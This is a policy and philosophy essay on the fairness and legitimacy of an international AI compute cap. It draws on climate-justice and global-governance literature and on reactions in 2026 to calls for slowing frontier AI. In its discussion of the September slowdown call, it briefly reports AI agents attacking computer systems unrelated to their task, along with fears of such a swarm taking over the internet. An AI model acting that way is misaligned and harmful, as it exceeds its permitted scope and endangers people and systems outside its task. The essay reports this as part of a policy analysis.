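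Shue's point about excess shares is harder to apply to chips. He distinguishes supplies that nature limits, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, from supplies that people can increase with money and effort, such as paper. Chips are like paper. Factories are sometimes short of capacity and export controls keep chips from some buyers, but in general the chips in an American data centre do not come out of a fixed stock that belongs to everyone. Without a cap on total compute, any wrong must therefore lie in the risk that developers impose, not in the number of chips they hold, and a country that used an enormous number of chips to forecast the weather would wrong nobody. A cap would create a fixed total, and each chip in one state's quota would then be a chip that no other state could have.

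Weisbach can answer the charge of extortion by saying again that the principle starts from the status quo without endorsing it. A family can pay a ransom without thinking the kidnapper deserves the money. If B refuses on principle, it is left with 60. This is a good answer for B but a weaker one for the treaty's designers, because paying one dangerous state may encourage others to become dangerous.

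Broome would accept such an injustice for the sake of agreement, but he limits the payment to the cost of stopping, which International Paretianism does not do. Under his proposal, A would receive only 5 and B would keep the rest of the gain. This is still unjust if A had no right to carry on, but it is much less than extortion, which usually means charging as much as the victim will pay. Under Broome's approach, developers could receive the lost value of a cancelled project, but not a permanent lead as well.

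### What a state counts as its interest

Posner and Weisbach defended International Paretianism in a 2013 issue of the Chicago Journal of International Law. In the same issue, the philosopher Dale Jamieson argued that the principle faces a dilemma because it is hard to say what a state's interest is. If interests are read broadly to include moral aims, the principle excludes almost nothing. A state might sincerely believe, as John F. Kennedy said in Berlin, that freedom is indivisible, and so count itself better off under a treaty that cost it a fortune and freed people elsewhere.

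The other half of the dilemma concerns the narrow reading, on which a state's interest is its economic welfare. Jamieson thinks the principle is then false, because states fight wars for human rights or democracy in remote places. He also cites California, which spent $4 billion on capital punishment over 34 years and executed thirteen prisoners. An economist could find some hidden benefit in such cases, but Jamieson replies that these explanations become vacuous at some point. Anyone who insists on them is treating the principle as an axiom that no evidence could refute.

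One reply is that the truth lies somewhere between the two readings, and exactly where is an empirical question. Suppose a government values a dollar to foreigners at two cents. It will give up $1 billion to bring the rest of the world $100 billion, because it values that benefit at $2 billion, but it will not give up $10 billion for the same result. The narrow reading is false of this government, because it has moral aims, but it would still reject most redistributive treaties.

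Jamieson accepts much of this. He agrees that there are practical limits to how redistributive a treaty can be if every state is to sign it, and he says that he and many other climate ethicists do not want a climate treaty to redistribute wealth in general. But he denies that International Paretianism helps to find those limits. Finding them depends on beliefs about particular countries, for which he thinks Posner and Weisbach supply little evidence. For example, understanding how the European Union and the United States act in climate talks requires knowing how widely Europeans share green ideas and how many Americans distrust treaties and international organisations.

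A broad reading of state interest does not always favour justice, either. A government that values leadership in AI for its own sake may refuse a treaty that would make its people richer and safer. Another may turn down a generous payment because it resents second-class status. If a state's interest can include generosity, it can also include pride, which may well be more common in a contest over AI.

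### Compute and everything else people have

If negotiators decide to consider fairness, they then have to choose between asking what share of compute would be fair on its own and asking what share would be fair given everything else people have. Simon Caney's *Climate Justice*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, calls the corresponding approaches to climate isolationism and integrationism. Isolationists set aside issues such as poverty, trade and migration, partly to keep the question simple and partly because people disagree so deeply about justice in general that a treaty based on a whole theory of it might never get written.

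An isolationist can still care a great deal about justice. Someone can think that rich countries should bear more of a climate treaty's burden because they are rich, without thinking that the treaty is a good way to spread wealth around the world. Similarly, one might think that richer guests should pay more of a restaurant bill without thinking that the bill should correct inequality between the guests. Kelleher complains that Posner and Weisbach overlook this possibility because they treat the question of who should bear the burden as a question about global redistribution.

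Integrationists reply that climate change affects things that other policies also affect, such as food, health and access to land, so the same principles should apply. It also shares causes and consequences with other problems. People emit carbon because they use energy, they use energy to escape poverty, and poverty affects how badly a drought hurts them. Caney has argued that people discussing who should pay for climate policy end up relying on general values anyway, such as a right to a decent standard of living.

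This objection to leaving justice out applies equally to one of the most popular ideas about climate justice, that everyone should have an equal right to emit. Caney's entry describes that idea as a paradigm of isolationism, whereas theories of justice are usually about the whole package of goods a person has. Suppose a treaty gave every country the same amount of compute per person. One country has cheap electricity, strong universities and large financial reserves, and another has none of these. Equal quotas would still leave them unequal, and the second country might not even be able to power its chips.

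People also want emissions, or chips, for what they can do with them. In an example from the entry, two people have the same standard of living, one using fossil fuel and the other solar power. The solar user emits less, but it is hard to see how that is unfair to her. Likewise, if hospitals in two countries get the same help from AI but only one country has the data centre, patients in the other have no complaint about the number of chips. The comparison does not hold where chips bring power. A foreign owner can cut off the service, and a government can put its own chips to military use, so some states will want compute at home even when they could rent all they need.

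Integrationists accept that some goods should be treated separately. Almost nobody thinks, for example, that a rich citizen should have fewer votes to make up for a large income. Authority over the cap, such as a seat on the council that grants exceptions, may be more like a vote than like money. If so, states could have a claim to an equal say in the treaty but not to equal amounts of compute.

An integrationist therefore cannot judge whether America's share of the world's compute is fair from the size of that share alone. This makes the view more plausible than equal quotas, but also harder to negotiate. Diplomats can write "equal shares per person" into a treaty in one line, but to apply "fair in the light of everything else" they would have to agree on what everything else is worth, and the isolationists' fear of deadlock is surely reasonable there.

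### Farber's moderate criticism

Farber is friendlier to *Climate Change Justice* than most reviewers are. He accepts that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail an agreement, but he thinks the book gives justice too small a place. He argues that its preference for cash over climate concessions commits the "fallacy of the hypothetical alternative", which means rejecting one policy because a better one can be imagined, without showing that anybody will carry it out. The book admits that rich countries find it hard to make development aid work even when they want to.

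Farber argues that cutting emissions wherever it costs the fewest dollars makes sense if governments compensate the losers afterwards. Without compensation, the treaty itself should be designed to try to equalise people's welfare losses. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, losing $100 reduces the welfare of someone on $2,000 a year about thirty times as much as that of someone on $60,000. It would then be better for the richer person to lose $1,000 than for the poorer one to lose $100.

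Farber also questions what counts as redistribution. Posner and Weisbach start from the treaty with the greatest net benefit, measured in money. By that measure, a film star's beach house may be worth millions and a Bangladeshi family's home a tiny fraction of that. Any attempt to treat the two losses more equally then looks like foreign aid. Kelleher finds a similar problem in the claim that an efficient treaty will produce a surplus for everyone to share. The claim is true if analysts measure costs and benefits by what people would pay or accept. If they measured the harm in lost years of healthy life, the treaty might not be able to leave every party at least as well off.

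The same distortion could affect estimates of a compute cap's value. A farmer in Malawi can pay very little to avoid being killed by an AI system, so an estimate based on willingness to pay would assign most of the benefit to rich countries and make any concession to Malawi look like a gift.

Farber thinks that Posner and Weisbach concede most of what a moderate critic wants. They find it plausible that developing countries should have more time before restrictions apply to them. They accept that part of the surplus might fund benefits for poor nations. They even say it would be "somewhat better" for wealthy nations to cut emissions by more than their own interests require, if poor nations would benefit substantially. The remaining disagreement is about how much to ask for, and Farber would ask for more, including help with the costs of adapting to a warmer climate.

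Not all of these concessions would suit a compute cap. A climate treaty can reasonably give a poor country extra time, because its emissions in the meantime add only a little to the warming. But giving a state ten more years to train models above the compute cap would defeat the cap's purpose. Offering money, or access to models below the cap, would weaken it much less.

### What is right and what will work

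Posner and Weisbach's case against redistribution is mainly a prediction that states will not sign a treaty that requires too much of them. Much of what their critics say does not contradict this prediction. Even if Shue is right that a state that charges for ending a wrong is a bully, and Gardiner is right that the charge resembles extortion, states could still refuse to sign a treaty on just terms. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, says that people who dismiss fairness rely on an archaic idea of sovereignty, but a government can still hold that idea and act on it. Caney's integrationism concerns what a fair share is. Jamieson's dilemma shows that the prediction needs evidence, but not that it is false. Farber makes the converse point that the danger of derailing the talks is no argument against the ethical claims.

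Other writers do contradict the prediction, arguing that an unfair treaty will lose members. Shue made an argument of this kind in 1992. According to Bunzl's review of *A Climate of Injustice*, Roberts and Parks argue that the climate crisis cannot end unless developing countries limit the growth of their emissions, which they will do only in an atmosphere of trust and mutual respect. Another review, published by the Carnegie Council during George W. Bush's presidency, observed that nearly all developing countries had refused to limit their emissions before the industrialised countries did so in earnest, and predicted that they would keep refusing. Farber also warns that negotiators can derail talks by refusing to take poor countries' ethical arguments seriously.

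The moral and diplomatic arguments for including justice are easy to confuse because the same people make both, but someone could accept either without the other. Falkner (2019), in *The unavoidability of justice – and order – in international climate politics*, places Shue's work where normative theory meets political reality. The publisher's description of Shue's *Climate Justice: Vulnerability and Protection* calls American negotiators' avoidance of justice both morally misguided and diplomatically counter-productive.

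In a compute treaty, the practical and moral arguments for fair terms apply most strongly to different states. The practical argument, that states will refuse unfair terms, matters most for China, whose refusal could prevent a cap from working at all. But China is one of the two countries racing to build the most dangerous systems, so it has a weak claim to be the victim of extortion. Countries that have no frontier developers and would live under the cap indefinitely have the strongest moral complaint, but few of them could stop the treaty from taking effect.

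## The view that a treaty needs legitimacy, not full justice

A country that cannot stop a compute treaty can still question whether anyone has the right to bind it. Some writers on international institutions argue that a treaty can have this authority even if it doesn't divide its benefits justly, provided it meets certain minimum standards. People similarly accept the authority of courts and tax offices that they think are unjust in some respects, and distinguish them from a gang that collects money by threats.

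### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) sets out an influential version of this view. It concerns bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN Security Council, which make rules for states but are not governments. The paper distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means that its officials may make rules and penalize violations, and that the people subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right.

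A compute cap could have the right to rule without people believing it does, or the reverse, so an opinion poll can measure only its sociological legitimacy. Suppose the United States and China adopted a cap that prevented a catastrophe and treated other countries decently, but most Indians believed it was a plot to keep India poor. The cap would have the right to rule, but few Indians would think so. If the two governments instead won public support for a cap while secretly training models that exceeded it, people would believe the cap had a right to rule that it lacked.

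Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring institutions to be fully just. States disagree so much about justice that if each supported only institutions it thought just, hardly any institution would have enough support to work. Refusing to support unjust institutions would also be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. But they don't think self-interest can replace a moral standard. States might all prefer any of five possible caps to no cap and still disagree about which one to support. Support based on moral reasons may also last when interests change or threats stop being credible.

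Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and a weak state's consent is often barely voluntary. A small democracy, for example, can hardly stay out of the WTO when doing so would badly damage its trade. They also reject global democracy as the standard, because no worldwide political community exists to exercise it. Their own standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states and three substantive conditions: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity. It also includes requirements about information and accountability.

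### The standard applied to a cap written by two states

Suppose the United States and China write a treaty that caps each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. They keep their existing models, they alone can grant exceptions, and they stop chipmakers from supplying any country that refuses inspection. The treaty has no end date and no review.

This cap initially does poorly on consent because India, Japan, Brazil and every European democracy would be bound by a rule they had no part in making. If they later signed to keep their supply of chips, their signatures would carry little moral weight. But Buchanan and Keohane treat the need for democracies' consent only as a strong presumption. They point out that a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. By the same reasoning, a democracy's objection would not count against the cap's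 legitimacy if the democracy objected only because it wanted to build superintelligence itself.

Minimal moral acceptability is easier to satisfy. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. A ban on enormous training runs violates none of these, and if the danger is real, it protects physical security. The ban would fail this test if its members enforced it by bombing data centres with people inside or cutting off chips that hospitals needed. Permanently excluding a country from advanced AI is a harder case. Buchanan and Keohane say that the content of human rights can change as the standard threats to people's interests change. If a country one day needed advanced AI to feed its people or treat their diseases, excluding it could become a serious injustice, even if it was not one when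 the treaty was signed.

To meet the standard of comparative benefit, an institution must provide something people could not otherwise get and must not be clearly worse than a feasible alternative. A working cap agreed by two states would be much better than no cap, but it might be clearly worse than a cap with the same ceiling that gave other countries some say. If negotiating the more inclusive cap took two years during a dangerous race, it would be better to adopt the two-state cap first. Ten years later, the two governments could no longer use lack of time to justify excluding other countries.

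The condition most at risk is integrity, which an institution lacks when its conduct differs grossly from its stated goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in the 1990s systematically relaxed enforcement against countries with rich and powerful patrons. A compute treaty would fail in the same way if Washington and Beijing approved each other's exceptions while sending inspectors to every medium-sized cluster in Africa. Only the strongest AI powers could exceed the ceiling by a wide margin, so enforcing it only against weak states would also miss most of the danger.

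The two-state cap would make its parties highly accountable, but only to each other. Each could watch the other by satellite and threaten to resume training, while Kenya could do neither. Buchanan and Keohane make the same complaint about the World Bank, which has long answered much more to its biggest donors than to the people its rules affect. They want outsiders to have enough information to challenge both what an institution decides and whom it answers to. If officials persistently withhold that information, outsiders should presume the worst, as a buyer would if a seller refused to let a mechanic examine a used car.

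A compute cap has a better reason for secrecy than most institutions do. Inspection reports could reveal military uses of chips, and an explanation of why a new algorithm calls for a lower ceiling might reveal the algorithm. But the members could publish how many exceptions they granted, to whom and for what size of run, and how many inspections each country received. Those figures would expose selective enforcement without revealing anything dangerous. Buchanan and Keohane accept that negotiators tend to posture when they bargain in public, but that is a reason to keep only the negotiations private, not the inspection figures.

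This cap therefore does well on human rights and benefit and badly on consent and accountability, while its integrity depends on what the two governments do. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more conditions it meets. They would still accept one that missed a condition or two if there were no feasible alternative, if the situation without it were grim enough, and if it had the means and the political will to correct the fault. Danger might plausibly excuse a cap adopted in an emergency, but there would be little sign of a will to correct it if its text made its drafters' privileges permanent and provided no occasion to reconsider them. On this view, the missing review clause harms the cap's legitimacy more than the unequal terms do.

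### Why states obey rules that nobody can enforce

States might not obey a cap even if it has the right to rule. The international lawyer Thomas Franck studied why states often follow rules without being forced to. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he says that a rule has a "compliance pull" when the states it addresses believe that it was made and is applied by the right process. This is mainly a theory of sociological legitimacy. Franck divides fairness into legitimacy and distributive justice, and thinks the two can conflict.

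A clear text strengthens the pull toward compliance. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as they could exploit it, which set hardly any limit. Its 1982 replacement uses measured distances. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is similarly definite, while a right to "a fair share of compute" would be as open-ended as the 1958 rule. Franck, who thinks fairness matters a great deal, observes that writing a standard of fairness into a rule can make the rule less definite and so easier to evade. This is a good reason to leave shares out of the text of a cap.

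Franck also thinks states respect a rule more when it treats like cases alike and makes exceptions on principle. Forgiving the debts only of countries whose names begin with A to M would seem absurd. Trade rules also depart from equal treatment when they let rich countries favour imports from poor ones, but this exception serves the rules' purpose of expanding trade for all. A compute cap could make a principled exception for inspected medical research if any country could apply for it, but not for two countries because they wrote the treaty.

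The remaining sources of pull toward compliance are symbols of authority and a connection to the wider rules by which states make law. Lightly armed UN peacekeepers have often restrained much stronger armies, and inspectors from a UN body might likewise get into an Indonesian data centre more easily than American or Chinese officials. The two-state cap is only weakly connected to those wider rules, since states have traditionally held that nobody may restrict their sovereignty without their consent.

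Franck's evidence is mostly individual cases, which support a modest conclusion. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, partly over the mining of its harbours, American lawyers had an apparently complete defence. The United States had reserved the right to decide for itself which disputes were domestic and so outside the court's jurisdiction. The lawyers did not use this defence, because nobody could credibly call mining another country's harbours a domestic matter. The clear wording limited what they were willing to argue, but the United States still ignored the judgment when it lost. The argument also risks circularity, since a pull towards compliance cannot explain compliance if compliance is our only evidence of the pull.

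Franck admits that states feel strong pressure to comply with even unjust rules once those rules are old, because they fear that removing them would weaken everything that depends on them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived long disputes over its legitimacy. An unfair compute cap might therefore become easier to defend with age, but it would lack that advantage in its first years.

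### What outsiders asked for in 2026

Governments outside the two leading powers spent much of 2026 asking for a say in AI governance. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". The article also reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

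Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wanted more than a say. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for investment in global public compute and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle from climate treaties that all countries share a duty but do not carry it equally. They believe the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy".

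In a September column for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) supports a temporary slowdown but warns that American and Chinese companies could use it to preserve their lead. Without wider access to AI, MK argues, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". MK wants India to open talks with the frontier states on a limited agreement with third-party inspection and a fixed review date, and criticizes the Indian government for not having made this case.

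The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year and back it with independent oversight. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to hold states to the deadline.

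Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). She argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people (谭, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, 2026).

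Guterres's framework would cover testing, transparency and oversight, and he did not propose a compute cap. These statements therefore show which complaints a cap would face, but not whether any country would refuse to join one. The officials asked for a voice and a basic level of access, not equal quotas. They may have asked only for what they thought they could get, and might ask for more once a treaty began to divide compute.

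### What a legitimate cap would contain

These demands are close to what Buchanan and Keohane's standard would require of a cap: a voice for outsiders, a scheduled review, an end date or a workable route to revision, and minimum access to safe AI. None of these requires equal shares.

Countries can have a voice in a treaty without having an equal vote. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view implies a law is illegitimate if states with unequal stakes made it by equal votes. The United States has far more money at stake in a compute ceiling than Barbados does, but a catastrophe would threaten both alike. Unequal financial stakes could therefore justify unequal votes on compensating companies, but they are a much weaker reason for unequal votes on how low the ceiling should be. Countries without an equal vote might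 still elect some members of the council that grants exceptions, nominate inspectors, and have a right to written reasons when the council rejects their objections.

Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create global institutions. For a compute cap, this could mean a review every five years. The review would have to cover who grants exceptions and who inspects whom, as well as the ceiling. A purely technical review would mostly lower the ceiling, which would bring more countries under rules they still could not change.

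If the cap lapses when a review ends without agreement, one strong state can restart the race by refusing to renew it. But if all the terms continue, the leading states can keep their privileges by blocking any change. Negotiators could let the cap continue until members change it, but have the leading states' exclusive control over exceptions expire after ten years unless the other members renew it. The leading states could still withdraw, but they could no longer keep their privileges just by stalling.

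The argument for guaranteeing Malawi a minimum of access to AI is stronger if it rests on the treaty's cap, which would forbid Malawi to build the most advanced AI for itself and so make it depend on others. The leading states would not owe Malawi access simply because they have most of the chips. Buchanan and Keohane warn against such "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources to carry it out. The minimum could be small. Giving 100 countries the use of 1,000 H100s each would take 100,000 chips, roughly what one training run at the loosest proposed ceiling would need. Regional pools or offers from the leading states could supply this access.

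### Too much justice, or too little

Someone persuaded by Posner and Weisbach could reply that these minimums are justice under another name, since council seats redistribute power and 100,000 chips cost money. This is partly right, because the ban on serious injustice is itself a principle of justice. But negotiators can work out what a fixed minimum would require of them before they sign, which they cannot do with an open claim to a just share. The objection is stronger against the reviews. Buchanan and Keohane want the standards for institutions to rise as people better understand what global justice requires, and an American negotiator could reasonably expect other countries to ask for more every five years. Fixing the minimum until the next review would reduce that risk but not remove it.

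Critics on the other side can argue that procedural requirements are not enough without distributive ones. Buchanan and Keohane concede that banning human rights violations does not address the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions and take unjustifiably large benefits from them. Their remedy is continuing, well-informed argument about what an institution should do, but a country can lose that argument every time. Kenya, for example, could have a seat, read every report and still be in the minority for thirty years. Grossman (2013), in *The Normative Legitimacy of International Courts*, similarly argues that state consent and fairness to the parties cannot justify a court whose rulings deeply affect people who are not parties. Buchanan and Keohane's best answer is that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful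 states dominating them.

Fair procedure also depends on resources. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their safety and set standards (王 and 陈 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A government that cannot test a model cannot dispute what inspectors say about it. Governments therefore need some access to compute and expertise for their voice to be worth having, so even a mainly procedural view requires distributing some resources.

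How much the treaty has to distribute depends on how long the cap lasts. Most excluded countries would lose little under a five-year emergency measure, so a voice and a small minimum of access seem enough. Under a permanent cap, they would give up more as AI became more useful, and a minimum fixed at 1,000 chips would make up for less and less of that loss.

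## What the strongest AI powers would accept

The United States and China would both have to agree to council seats, regular reviews and guaranteed access to AI for poorer countries. Each government has a minimum it will accept, and justice can shape only the terms still open once both minimums are met. How much remains open depends mostly on how dangerous the two governments think an unlimited AI race would be.

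### A worked example

Suppose a treaty caps the world's AI compute at 100 units and divides them among three parties. A is the leading power, B is its main rival, and all other countries count as one party. Let s be a party's share of the cap, g the value it puts on the extra safety, and o its outside option, all in units of compute. The party joins if

s + g ≥ o

so the smallest share it will accept is o − g. This is the participation constraint behind International Paretianism, with compute and safety as separate terms.

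Without a treaty, A expects a position worth 70 units, B one worth 45, and the others one worth 10. These add up to more than the 100 units shared under the treaty because everyone would go on building chips. A values the extra safety at 20 units, B at 15 and the others at 8, so the smallest shares they would accept are 50, 30 and 2. These total 82, and the remaining 18 units could be divided in any way without making the treaty unacceptable to any of them.

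Those 18 units are the treaty surplus, and a fairer division has to come from them. The others would have 20 units if they received the whole surplus, and 2 if A and B took nine each. Every party would sign a treaty with either division, so feasibility can't decide between them.

The surplus changes quickly with the leaders' view of the danger, and with what B thinks it deserves:

| Case | A's minimum | B's minimum | Others' minimum | Total | Left over |
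|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 50 | 30 | 2 | 82 | 18 |
| Leaders see less danger (gains of 10 and 5) | 60 | 40 | 2 | 102 | none |
| Leaders see more danger (gains of 35 and 25) | 35 | 20 | 2 | 57 | 43 |
| Original numbers, B insists on parity | 50 | 50 | 2 | 102 | none |
| More danger, B insists on parity | 35 | 35 | 2 | 72 | 28 |

If A and B value safety at only 10 and 5, no division can satisfy everyone, but if they value it at 35 and 25, the treaty could distribute 43 units of compute on whatever principle its members chose. The amount available to distribute rises by one unit for each extra unit of perceived safety and falls by one for each unit added to anyone's outside option.

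Fear also weakens a country's bargaining position. If the other countries valued safety at 10 units instead of 8, they would sign a treaty that gave them no compute. A campaign that alarmed only Kenya and Indonesia would therefore make them more likely to accept unfair terms. The same alarm in the United States and China would make those two countries more willing to accept fair terms.

Better inspection has much the same effect as greater alarm. Suppose A and B each think there is an even chance that the other will cheat, and that cheating would cancel the whole safety gain. Their expected safety gains fall to 10 and 7.5, and the surplus falls from 18 units to half a unit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. People who want a fairer cap therefore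 have their own reason to care about inspection methods such as satellites and chip counts.

### When the rival demands parity

With the original numbers, suppose B refuses any treaty that gives it less than A. A will not accept less than 50, so B must also get 50, and the others' 2 units bring the total to 102 again. Equality would require giving B 20 units more than its minimum, but only 18 are available. By insisting on equality, B turns down a treaty that could have left it up to 18 units better off.

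Parity between the leaders becomes feasible when they are more afraid. If A values safety at 35 and B at 25, A will accept 35 units, B can also have 35, and 28 remain. Without B's demand for parity, 43 would remain. That demand is itself a claim of justice, but it competes with poorer countries' claims to the same surplus.

When a treaty falls two units short, A and B can also rescue it by giving the others nothing, provided they don't need the others' consent. Two shares of 50 then fit exactly under the cap, as do shares of 60 and 40 when both leaders see less danger.

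### What the arithmetic leaves out

States may care about rank as well as about what they have. If A insists on staying 20 units ahead and B insists on equality, no division satisfies both, however large the surplus, unless one of them gives up its condition. Rank can matter for security, because the size of the gap may determine whether a state can still defend itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on why a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, considers what happens if superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival would then rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack on the project to letting it succeed.

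The example also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's numbers. But governments are unsure of the danger and have a reason to understate their fear of it, since a party that seems not to need the treaty can ask for more. If A claims that safety is worth only 10 units to it and B claims only 5, their demands rise to 60 and 40. If both are bluffing, they will have lost a treaty that both wanted.

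A party that can wait longer, or make the other's alternative worse, will usually get more of the surplus, whether or not it has the better claim. If A cut off B's chips and so lowered B's outside option from 45 to 35, B's minimum would fall to 20 and the surplus would grow to 28. A would have created the ten extra units by harming B, and would be well placed to keep them. The arithmetic therefore shows how much the parties could divide according to justice, but it doesn't show that they will.

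### Fairness to the rival and fairness to everyone else

The leaders need each other's consent, so they have to discuss fairness between themselves, even when one thinks the other's complaint has no merit. Neither government is under the same pressure to deal with a complaint from Nigeria.

Unlike a compute treaty, a climate treaty needs many states' cooperation from the start, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would leave most emissions unregulated, and factories could move to countries outside it. Climate negotiators therefore have to consider what those many states think is fair. The United States and China hold so much of the world's compute that they could begin a compute treaty without anyone else.

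If someone else would soon catch up, as Scher and colleagues expect, the leaders could not continue alone for long. They would then need inspectors in many more countries, and the other countries' minimum of 2 units would become a real constraint. The leaders might meet that minimum with a share of the compute or with payments outside the cap, but they might also threaten to withhold chips.

At least at first, then, a treaty could be completely fair between Washington and Beijing while giving everyone else nothing. Since both powers could accept such a treaty, objections to it have to rest on morality or on what will happen to it later.

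### The September call for a slowdown

The events of late 2026 are a rough test of how the two governments see these matters. A government may reject a slowdown because it thinks the terms are unfair, because it would lose an advantage, or because it does not believe the danger is real. Better terms can address a complaint of unfairness, and matching restraint by the rival can reduce the fear of losing an advantage, but neither will persuade a government that sees no danger.

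Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

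Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose a compute cap or a halt to training. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon backed his call.

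In the essay, Amodei also promised that the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them, neglect safety, and perhaps gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese report, says he expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly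 over the next 3-5 years".

These requests are consistent if the aim is to let American companies slow down safely on their own, but they are a poor opening offer for a treaty with China. In the example, denying B chips reduces its outside option from 45 to 35, which should lower the minimum it would accept from 30 units to 20. But if B concludes that the talk of safety is a pretext, it may value the treaty's safety at 5 instead of 15. Its minimum would then return to 30, cancelling A's gain from the pressure.

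### Washington's objection

Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank sees a hopeful reading, that Chinese cooperation would change Bessent's mind, and a gloomier one, that it would not.

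President Trump rejected the slowdown that same weekend, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Some commentators agreed, including Leavy (2026), who called the plan a gift to China in the title of an article praising Trump's instincts.

Bessent and Trump both objected to losing an advantage, but Bessent's objection is easier to meet. If he meant what he said, inspectors who could show that China had slowed down would remove his reason for refusing. Trump's objection would remain even if China complied perfectly, because a country that wants to stay ahead loses something under any treaty that lets its rival catch up. The simple arithmetic omits this concern with rank.

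American officials complain about a different kind of unfairness. They accuse Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. A government that thinks its rival caught up by copying will be less willing to treat it as an equal under a cap.

American policy also reflects more concern about the danger than these remarks suggest. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration set up an unpublished and effectively compulsory licensing system for frontier models during 2026. The administration also used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. A government that saw no danger would be unlikely to do this to its own leading company. But a government can license models at home while still racing other countries to develop AI, so the licensing system does not show how much compute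 Washington would give up for a treaty.

### Beijing's objections

Beijing's response mixed all three kinds of objection. Stan reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", which meant treating a chief executive's blog post like a statement of American policy. The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Both statements are mainly about lost advantage. They accuse the United States of trying to hold China back, and the request for chip restrictions is good evidence for that accusation.

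It is unclear whether China's foreign ministry was rejecting the call for pacing when it dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. Amodei had warned both that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) treats the ministry's reply as an answer to the call for pacing, while The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) connects it with the warning about China and the proposed limits on chip sales. A government can find that warning offensive and still worry about losing control of AI.

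Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the clearest complaint of unfairness. He said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips and openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Americans also questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, but allowed that Amodei's concern might be genuine.

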